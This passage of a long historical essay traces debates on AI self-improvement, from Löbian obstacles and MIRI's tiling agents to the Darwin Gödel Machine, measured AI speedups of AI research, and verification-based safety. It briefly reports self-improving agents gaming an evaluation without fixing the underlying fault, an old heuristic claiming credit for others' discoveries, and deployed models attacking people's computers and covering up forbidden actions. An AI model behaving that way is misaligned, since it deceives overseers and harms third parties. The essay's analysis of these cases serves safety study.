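In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study what any automatic check on self-modification can achieve, whether or not it uses proofs. They define a gate as a program that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed update, and prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

Suppose a program counts as good if it prints 1, and the current program prints 0. A proposed replacement, Q, runs the gate on its own code, then prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. Accepting Q therefore lets through a useless update, and rejecting it misses an improvement. Adding chance does not help. If a gate that tossed coins could be right at least two-thirds of the time in every case, a program could try every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict, which would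 always be right, and the example of Q rules that out.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem. They also prove a version for a program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and have checked their main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Like Rice's theorem, the result does not rule out a gate that demands proofs and rejects some good updates. The Löbian obstacle is a separate difficulty because it can stop an agent from approving even an exact copy of itself as a successor.

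The guarantees return if the designers limit the problem. With a finite list of proposals and a fixed time limit for testing, a program can run every proposal and pick one that scores better within that time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to self-improving AI systems. It cites Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle, and replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

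Such limits can hide a steady decline. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises the score within the time limit but lowers the true score. This might happen with a railway timetable program if its makers tested each version on 30 days of traffic. Each new version could pass the test by saving an hour of delay during those 30 days but make the railway worse overall by adding two hours in the month after.

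## 2013–2024: Did the mathematics bear on real AI?

When Yudkowsky announced the tiling paper on LessWrong in 2013, several readers accepted its theorems but doubted that they had much to do with any AI people would build. The paper's agent acts only on formal proofs, while most AI researchers were working on programs that learn from data. The dispute later mattered to Open Philanthropy, which had to decide how much of this research to fund.

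### An arbitrary model?

A reader named Jonah asked why anyone should model a self-improving AI as a theorem prover. Jonah thought one could just as well model it as China's economy, which improves itself and has more or less kept to the "goal" of raising GDP, or as a chess program that learns which features of a position lead to wins. If there were ten billion models this plausible, Jonah argued, work on any one of them would almost certainly be wasted. Jonah expected the first AGI to have many interacting modules, as a brain does, and no explicit utility function. It seemed better to Jonah to wait until researchers knew what kind of system they had to make safe.

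Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to replace a vague worry about goals with a simple model in which one definite thing goes wrong, so that researchers could say exactly why a solution fails to carry over to other cases. For example, having a small verifier check an untrusted program works for proofs but not for probabilities. He said the paper was not a blueprint for an AI or a prediction that Löb's theorem would stop anyone from building one. He added that he would also welcome a paper on how one economy could build another while keeping the prices of certain basic goods fixed.

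This is a reasonable defence of starting with a simple model, since ideas developed for one model often help with others. But Jonah also objected to the lack of feedback. Engineers who find that a material is too weak for any bridge can rule out every design that uses it, but nobody could compare a tiling agent with a working AGI to see whether the model had left out something essential.

Jonah also questioned the understanding claim. Another reader had stated it almost word for word, saying that people who want to build something that reasons must understand reasoning, or they won't know what they are getting. Jonah answered that one can build a window shade without knowing how it blocks light and still know that it will. That is true of a shade, because one can test it by holding it up to the window and it will work the same way tomorrow, but it is much less clear for a program whose code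 may change.

### Do people meet Löb's theorem?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, thought MIRI treated self-modification as too separate from everything else. He wrote that almost any form of learning is self-modification, so existing programs were doing it all the time. In Yudkowsky's 2002 terms, though, most of that learning is weak self-improvement, whereas the tiling paper was about replacing the learning procedure itself.

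Steinhardt also pointed out that people predict their own future behaviour fairly well without running into Löb's theorem, and asked why AI should be any different. This is strong evidence against the capability claim, because it shows that a mind can be highly intelligent without solving the problem. Christiano replied that people may manage this, but nobody understood how. There was still no formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality."

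Fallenstein imagined a computer running an exact copy of Steinhardt's brain, which tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected the copy either to lose its values along the way or to stop early, because ordinary human reasoning could not make it confident enough about each change. People don't rewrite their own brains, so their success at predicting themselves is weak evidence about which would happen.

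Steinhardt had another reason to doubt that MIRI's work was urgent. He thought most of the problems it studied would have to be solved for any advanced AI, safe or not, so other researchers would solve them along the way. On this view, the capability claim weakens the case for MIRI's work, because the more capability depends on a theory, the less a charity is needed to develop that theory. Christiano agreed that the results were probably either necessary for every AI or useless for every AI. He still saw value in finding the important ideas early, because people would have more time to work out their consequences.

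### Guarantees without Löb's theorem

Steinhardt noted that engineers routinely prove facts about programs despite Rice's theorem, and that an AI could choose rewrites that are easy to analyse. He suggested sorting the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and recording which groups can lead to which.

For the timetable program, the groups might be "tracks clear", "two trains approaching the same stretch" and "collision". An arrow runs from one group to another if the new code could lead from at least one state in the first to a state in the second. If no chain of arrows runs from "tracks clear" to "collision", the new code is safe when it starts from any clear state, and nobody has to check every state. The method will reject some safe code, because a single state that never occurs in practice can create an arrow.

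Fallenstein answered that the Löbian obstacle has nothing to do with Rice's theorem. People might verify the first AI in this way, but not the millionth in a line of successors, because a far more intelligent AI will have designed it on principles they don't know. They have to argue from general principles that each AI builds only safe successors. The first AI has to make the same argument, and it meets the Löbian obstacle when it tries. The reply is convincing if an AI will approve a long line of successors by itself. It is weaker if people or a fixed program check every new version, although the checkers must then be able to understand what they are checking.

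They also discussed a statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid a separate chance of failure at each of a billion rewrites, and Steinhardt suggested using a supermartingale, a random quantity that is never expected to rise. Let R be a risk score between 0 and 1 that reaches 1 if the AI's goals are ruined. The condition is

E[R after the next rewrite] ≤ R now

If this holds at every step, the chance that R ever reaches 1 is no greater than R's starting value, however many rewrites the AI makes. Suppose R starts at 1/64, and each rewrite either doubles it or reduces it to 0 permanently, with equal probability. Each rewrite leaves the expected score unchanged. The AI's goals are ruined only if the score doubles six times in a row, which has a probability of 1/64, or about 1.6%.

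Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, since it did not explain how to build an AI that meets the condition. Steinhardt replied that a restatement can suggest methods. For instance, an AI might take a risk only when it expects to learn something that reduces later risks by at least as much. Yudkowsky did not see where the first reliable estimate of R would come from, because test results are a poor guide once circumstances change.

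If someone could establish the condition, self-modification would have a rigorous basis in the sense of the stability claim, using probability theory where MIRI had used logic. Steinhardt objected to one kind of rigour, but had not shown that an AI could keep its goals without any rigorous basis.

### Safety from the ground up

Steinhardt discussed the subject again in October 2013, when he, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", so MIRI's own leadership did not hold the capability claim. Muehlhauser compared a safe AI to autopilot software, which engineers design differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees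 about its behavior.

Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe for a Friendly AI to include a vision system that learns from data and whose inner workings nobody understands. Yudkowsky was largely happy to include one if a well-understood algorithm did the learning and the system only formed beliefs. He was much more worried about learned parts that choose actions, especially actions that change the AI itself, because one error there could permanently alter the AI's purpose. He also thought that a safe design could include many kinds of parts, but that nobody could add safety to a finished AI built without it.

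Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said he trusted them for exactly what they covered. After 1,000 successful draws from a barrel that never changes, he would trust the next one. But he argued that a superintelligence would face conditions that had never been tested. He would gladly accept a 99.999% chance of success, but he did not believe that statistical testing could establish even 90%.

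Yudkowsky also said he had never had much hope of making an unprepared AGI project's AI safe by handing it a set of results thirty years later. He expected the work to help a project that had taken safety seriously from the start, possibly MIRI's own. Critics who complained that the mathematics did not fit other people's AI were therefore asking for something he had not promised, but his position also meant that the research might be useless if somebody else built AGI first.

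### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It asked four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) and eight outside academics to assess five recent results that MIRI had chosen. Four were on logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The fifth, Fallenstein and Kumar's work in the HOL4 proof assistant, impressed its reviewer most. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

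The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

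Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant so far. The funder was unsure of its own judgement and thought few other donors would support such unusual research. It also credited MIRI with describing the problem of aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was working on it.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. If so, the reviews are hard to use as evidence in either direction. A reader later suggested that the four advisers might share a blind spot, since all of them either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Another replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning.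 Christiano was also the most optimistic of the four.

One of the five results was an early version of logical induction, which had not yet gone to outside reviewers. It later received a very positive review from a leading machine learning researcher. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy gives that review as a main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall, but now saw a stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. In February 2019 it granted another $2,652,500 over two years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019).

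### Dewey's estimates and MIRI's answer

Dewey (2017) explained his doubts in more detail in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. "Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's name for research on how an AI should reason and decide, including tiling and logical induction. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* had given this research priority because it offered the most questions people could already work on.

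Dewey found the most persuasive argument for the research to be that people may at some point be unable to correct a powerful AI, and even a small mistake in its design could then be disastrous. On this argument, designers without a satisfactory account of how an AI should reason will probably make many mistakes. This is the understanding claim, and it does not depend on Löb's theorem or on any other particular way an AI might fail.

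He agreed with much of this, but doubted that MIRI's theories would describe the AI that people actually built. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He gave these rough probabilities:

| Statement | Dewey's estimate |
|---|---|
| The theory will apply to advanced AI | 25% |
| A mature theory would significantly help, if little other alignment research took place | 20% |
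| A mature theory would significantly help, given the other research | 10% |
| Other research, especially on learning to reason from people, is more promising | 75% |

Dewey also expected that if a lack of theory left AI with many unknown problems, some would show up in early systems, while people could still respond. He acknowledged that certain failures would appear only in an AI powerful enough to hide its intentions until it could act on them. His 10% was still enough to make him support some of this research, because few others would fund it. He thought MIRI was about the right size.

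Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, answered that he did not expect the code of an AGI to need to be "literally bug-free or literally proven-safe". Yudkowsky had asked for much more in 2005, when he demanded a provable invariant. Soares worried about early decisions that look minor but make a system very hard to align later. His example was the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That choice, made in the early 1970s, was still causing security flaws decades later.

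According to Soares, MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any AI that reasons about the physical world will face it, and its designers will need to know how it is reasoning. He compared this to the way Bayes's work on probability helps machine learning, and did not claim that each of MIRI's problems corresponded to a particular disaster. The comparison makes his claim more plausible but harder to test, because a theory could be useful in this broad way even if no one could predict where.

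Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the arguments for this research into four kinds. One is that it could clear up confusion, and another is that it could help researchers specify a safe AI precisely. By 2017 MIRI was relying mainly on the argument about confusion.

### Christiano's alternative

Christiano proposed a different approach in *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016). By "prosaic AGI" he meant AGI built with methods much like those already in use, which "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" (quoted in Ngo, 2026, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*). He argued that if such an AGI was possible, researchers should work out how to align it, and could start without waiting for a new theory of reasoning. He was disagreeing with people who thought, as Jonah had, that useful work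 had to wait until they knew what powerful AI would look like, and with people who thought prosaic AGI was probably impossible to align.

One of his proposals was to strengthen human supervision as the AI improved. Suppose a manager wants a better timetable than she could write herself. She divides the job into small questions, such as which drivers are free on Sunday, has copies of the current AI answer them, and combines the answers. Engineers then train a new AI to produce the same result directly, and the manager uses copies of the new AI for a harder job. This is a form of recursive self-improvement, because each version helps to supervise the next. But it relies on people approving each small step of reasoning, whereas a tiling agent relies on proof.

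Christiano thought the AI did not need a perfect understanding of human values. Even with a vague idea of what people want, it could tell that they would object to being killed, and it would ask them when it was unsure. He expected it to correct its remaining errors over time. But small losses could build up over rounds of training, as they could over a series of rewrites. Yudkowsky objected that the proposal hid the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the copies.

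In the discussion of Dewey's review, a reader worried that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano agreed with the basic point, but said his approach was also more concrete and so easier to criticise. He added that MIRI's approach would face many of the same difficulties. For example, a logical inductor, like a neural network, can predict well for a long time and then fail badly in a new situation. He therefore thought researchers should work on the shared difficulties before decision theory or self-reference. The reader still doubted that an AI limited to methods its supervisor approved of could keep up with a rival without such limits.

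Ngo, who once worked at OpenAI, thinks events have proved Christiano right about how AGI would be built, which counts heavily against the capability claim. But he also thinks Christiano and MIRI both treated a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build an aligned AGI from scratch, and overlooked that people might use it to align neural networks that others had built without it.

### The cannonball and the Moon

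MIRI made its fullest public case for theory in autumn 2018. Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* is set in a world where people have aircraft but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, a researcher, explains that nobody knows where to point a rocket to reach the Moon. Her institute is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Her visitor, Alfonso, objects that nobody plans to fire a spacecraft from a cannon.

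Beth agrees, and says that the cannon is not a design. She argues that if her colleagues cannot solve the problem even without air resistance or mountains, they must be confused about something that will also matter for a real rocket, and that steering by trial and error will not make up for the missing ideas. One of her problems, "tiling positions", is a joke about tiling agents. It concerns how a cannonball can return to its starting point and repeat its path. Soares had taken the same approach in 2015, when he asked what MIRI would still be unable to solve if the task were far simpler.

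*Embedded Agency*, which Garrabrant and Demski first published online that autumn, gave a less fanciful version of the argument. They contrast someone playing a video game with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The player has a fixed set of buttons and cannot be damaged by the game. The agent is smaller than the world it has to understand, and is made of parts that it or anything else can change. Standard theories of rational choice describe the player, but every real AI is in the agent's position. This answers Jonah better than the tiling paper did, because theorem provers, chess programs and brains are all part of the world.

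There may still be no simple theory of such agents. Newton's laws described both cannonballs and the Moon, and astronomers could check them against centuries of observations. In the comments on Ngo's *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), one reader argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo replied that motion before Newton and life before Darwin must have looked equally unpromising. Another commenter, who had contributed early results on cooperation based on Löb's theorem, found the field extremely enjoyable as mathematics and philosophy but saw little connection with the AI now being developed.

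### MIRI changes course

MIRI had already moved much of its effort elsewhere by the time these defences appeared. Its *2018 Update* (2018) describes a programme, begun in 2017, that aimed at "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. MIRI sought software engineers for the programme and decided to keep new results private by default, so outsiders had little chance to judge whether this research was any more relevant to real AI than the published theorems.

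Two years later, in *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the new programme had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) attributes the decision to less concrete progress than expected, and says MIRI was looking for approaches with better odds of success. Work continued on agent foundations, including the problems in *Embedded Agency*, so the new programme's failure is not direct evidence against the older mathematics.

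The change in 2024 went further. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024), the institute's new chief executive, wrote that alignment research as a whole was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI now put policy and public communication ahead of research, and sought an international halt to the development of AI more intelligent than people. Its leaders had concluded that other people would build powerful AI before anyone found a theory for making it safe, not that AI could be made safe without one.

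## 2017 onwards: Trained networks, and self-improvement checked by tests

The powerful AI that MIRI expected other people to build took the form of large neural networks. A neural network calculates with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program measures the network's error on some examples, changes the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process with more examples. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, and further training rewards it for useful answers.

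People can do all this without a theory of how the finished network reasons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, says on its research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The models improved quickly anyway. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours.

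AI has therefore become very capable without a rigorous account of its own reasoning. This doesn't quite refute the capability claim, because that claim is about self-modification, and ordinary training is mostly weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's 2002 sense. People write the training procedure, and the network doesn't change it. Programs that rewrite themselves are a better test of the claim.

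### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a self-improving program by dropping Schmidhuber's demand for proof. They believed that most changes to an AI cannot, in practice, be proven beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, might help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. So they tried each change and measured the result.

Their agents write software. Each consists of a language model and some ordinary Python code that lets the model read files, run commands and edit programs. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent rewrites only the Python. The system repeats five steps:

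1. It keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains one simple agent. A Gödel machine keeps only its current program, and a rewrite may erase everything that came before.
2. It picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chance of becoming a parent and existing children lower it, but every agent has some chance. A Gödel machine always rewrites its current self.
3. The parent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes one new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. Schmidhuber's searcher works through all possible programs, giving shorter ones more time, whether or not they look useful.
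4. The system tests the child on programming tasks. On the main benchmark, ten tasks show whether it can still edit code, fifty more give a rough score, and the best agents face another 140. A Gödel machine checks whether the last line of a proof fits its target theorem.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. A Gödel machine installs a rewrite only after proving that this is better than continuing to search.

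To see how the second step spreads the work, suppose an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks and has three children gets a weight of 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. An agent that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.3, so it is three times as likely to become the next parent.

The third step depends on the language model. Small random changes to code usually break it, which is why Leitl, when he argued for evolution, had hoped to find a "magic" mutation function. A model trained on large amounts of human code can propose changes that usually make sense. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an earlier system that used such models as "intelligent mutation operators". Leitl's approach has worked with this kind of mutation function, which learned from human programmers rather than being evolved in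 machine code as he had proposed.

### What the agents gained

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. They also took the best agent from the SWE-bench run and tested it with other language models and on Polyglot, which it had never seen. These are results of 2025:

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
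| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The scores look modest now, since Favaro and Clark report that models have nearly reached the maximum on SWE-bench. But the comparison with two restricted versions of the system is still informative. In one version, the first agent made all the edits, so the editor never improved. The agents it produced got better in the early rounds, and then the gains tapered off. The full system did better, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements.

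The other version had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, so one bad edit made later progress harder. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, but the archive let the system keep building on them. A Gödel machine could also accept a temporary loss, because its utility covers the whole future, but it would have to prove beforehand that later gains would outweigh the loss.

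Most of the successful changes were practical. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, but its descendants could view selected lines and replace specific text. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

The system could not rewrite its archive, its rule for choosing parents or its language model. EURISKO had a similar limit after Lenat stopped its rules from changing part of its code. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure for modifying agents.

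Some of Zhang and colleagues' agents gamed an evaluation by raising the score without fixing the fault it was supposed to detect. One of EURISKO's heuristics had done something similar more than forty years earlier by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. People caught both tricks by looking at what the programs had done. Zhang and colleagues' archive makes this easier because it records every change and which agent made it.

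Zhang and colleagues reject the capability claim but take the worries behind the other two seriously. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could make an agent's goals worse over successive generations. They also warn that the code could become too complicated for people to follow. They kept the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and reported no sign of malicious behaviour.

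Their tests were good enough for choosing a better programmer, but they could not have ruled out rare failures. For an agent that solves about half of 200 tasks, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so a rise from 20% to 50% is clearly real. But an agent that passed all 200 could still fail more than 1% of the time, which is far too often for the billion rewrites in Yudkowsky's argument about accumulating risk.

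### Better estimates and faster training

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that scores well is also good at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues first described in October 2025, does not rely on this assumption. It uses a measure that *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) calls clade-level metaproductivity. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants.

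Suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks, but its two children solve only 30% and 34%. Agent B solves 40%, and its two children solve 48% and 56%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to build on A, because A has the higher score and the same number of children. The newer system would favour B, because B's descendants do better.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from May 2025, also uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to select them. Novikov and colleagues, who built it, applied it to the code that trains Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve itself runs on. It sped up one important calculation by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. If each generation of models cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take about seventy generations. The example fits Wei Dai's 2004 suggestion that a self-improving program should look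 for faster ways to get the same results, since correctness is then easy to define.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) continues the work on self-improving coding agents with what its subtitle calls "comparative evolution".

The strongest results of 2026 go further. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a long survey on a Chinese technology site whose title means "recursive self-improvement", covers work up to 21 November. It counts a system as improving itself only if the change lasts beyond the current task. A model that thinks longer about one problem doesn't qualify, because it is the same model the next time someone uses it. Three of its examples are:

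- ELITE, which changes the code around a fixed language model, raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming tasks, from 60.0% to 85.6%.
- AIDE² ran for eight days without human help and found seven improvements.
- Self-Rewriting lets a model edit its own weights. A model with 27 billion weights improved over eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematical problems it had not seen.

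Self-Rewriting comes closest to the old idea of a seed AI, because the language model itself changes. The same method repaired a damaged copy of the model, raising its score on an image test from 7% to 70%. But smaller models either gained nothing from editing their weights or made themselves worse. Like EURISKO when it edited its control loop, they could change their own machinery but lacked the competence to benefit much from doing so.

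Huxiu concludes that nobody has yet completed the whole self-improvement loop. One obstacle is the cost of checking. People had long objected that proofs were too expensive for self-improving AI. Tests are far cheaper than such proofs would be, but verification still took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the total cost of self-improvement in the study *RSI Tax*. The study also found that simpler methods used about two-thirds less text from the language model.

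### How much of AI research has AI taken over?

The largest experiment in self-improvement is happening inside AI companies, where people and models together build the next generation of models. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the division of labour in November 2026. AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

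Companies measure AI's share of the work in different ways. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic announced in September that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Anthropic counts Claude as "leading" when it can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Huxiu reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of proposed code changes involved very little human interaction.

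The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, considers an engineer who used to spend half the week coding and half on other work, such as choosing and interpreting experiments. He supposes that every project needs both in fixed proportion. Even if coding became instant, the engineer could only double the time spent on the other work, and so finish at most twice as many projects, with twice as much code. If code output has risen eightfold, engineers must be writing more code for each project, and the extra code is probably worth less to them. Kwa's colleagues disagree with some of his conclusions.

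For a more direct estimate, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal test results, computing budgets and staffing data, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times the old one.

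The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it.

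In 1998, Hanson asked Yudkowsky for evidence that better AI would speed up its own improvement. METR's estimate is such evidence, although the effect almost disappears at the low end of the estimate's range. It doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's picture of a single program rewriting itself, because the system that is speeding up includes a large company, its staff and its data centres. In that respect, the speedup looks more like the social growth that Hanson described. Hanson's expectation that no isolated project would pull far ahead is harder to judge while the acceleration continues.

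Anthropic had set itself a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing that research. Anthropic wrote in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it.

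METR (2026), in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

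Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Such forecasts assume that the acceleration will compound, which one doubling cannot establish. But the companies have got this far through training, testing and human judgement, without proving that any change was an improvement. The capability claim would now have to apply to some later stage, when those methods stop working.

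### Have the goals stayed the same?

These systems have hardly tested the stability claim. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the goal is a score that a fixed program calculates, and an agent cannot give its descendants a different goal by editing its own code. A descendant that pursued something else would score badly unless doing so also raised its score. AI companies likewise give each new model its goals through training that people design. A seed AI that chose its successor's goals would lack both safeguards, the fixed score and the training designed by people.

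Models sometimes behave in ways their makers didn't want. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. This shows that training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals. It isn't evidence that goals drift when an AI rewrites itself, since people trained these models. But if AI takes over more of the design of that training, choosing the right goal will be hard to separate from keeping it.

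### Guaranteed safe AI

The search for guarantees continued, with less attention to how an AI could trust its own proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that every safety-critical AI should come with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable;
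- a verifier, which provides a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

Omohundro was one of the authors, as was Christian Szegedy, who had questioned Goertzel's grades of self-modification on SL4 in 2002.

For the timetable program, the world model would describe tracks, signals, braking distances and how often equipment fails. The specification might be that the chance of two trains meeting on the same stretch of track stays below one in a billion per day. The verifier would check each new timetable against both. A large network whose workings are hard to understand could propose the timetables, since nobody would have to trust it.

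This arrangement largely avoids the Löbian obstacle, as long as people keep the verifier fixed. The AI never has to prove that a successor's proofs are sound, because the same outside program checks every version. However, the AI cannot improve the verifier, which was the part of the Gödel machine that caused problems in 2004.

Critics have concentrated on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has the models or the measurements to prove much about something as complicated as a human body. Railways are a favourable case, because engineers built them to be predictable. An AI that gives medical advice or negotiates contracts acts on people, and no one can write down how people will respond. Supporters can answer that a bound which allows for uncertainty is better than none. That is true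 if the model's estimates of uncertainty are roughly right, but the verifier cannot check this.

Goertzel had also objected in 2010 that "safety" is too vague to formalise. The newer proposals narrow the problem with a separate specification for each use of AI, whereas Yudkowsky had wanted one invariant for everything an AI might ever do. This loses some of what he wanted, because separate guarantees about timetables, signals and ticket prices do not amount to a guarantee about an AI that can move between tasks.

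### Seventeen million lines of proof

The old objection that the proofs would be too long or too hard for anyone to find has lost most of its force. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without a break. The communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the mathematician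 Michael Rubinstein, reports computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a version of only 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November.

Yudkowsky admired the same arrangement in chip design in 2006, when people still had to choose the intermediate results. AI can now do much of that work too. Proofs about ordinary software are also becoming more practical. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists work showing that language models make formal verification feasible "at a much larger scale".

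Mathematicians could rely on the checker because they agreed on what it had to check. The zeta function is a particular function of complex numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis is the claim that, apart from some well-known exceptions, every input where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This claim takes only a few lines to write in Lean. A person can read those lines, confirm that they express the hypothesis, and let the machine check the other 17 million lines.

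No comparable specification exists for "this AI's goals are good for people". Nobody has even stated exactly what "this network has the same goals as the last one" means, because nobody knows how to read a goal from billions of weights. More powerful provers don't help with this, because given a flawed specification, they will only prove faster that the AI meets it. Yudkowsky's 2005 plan had the same weakness.

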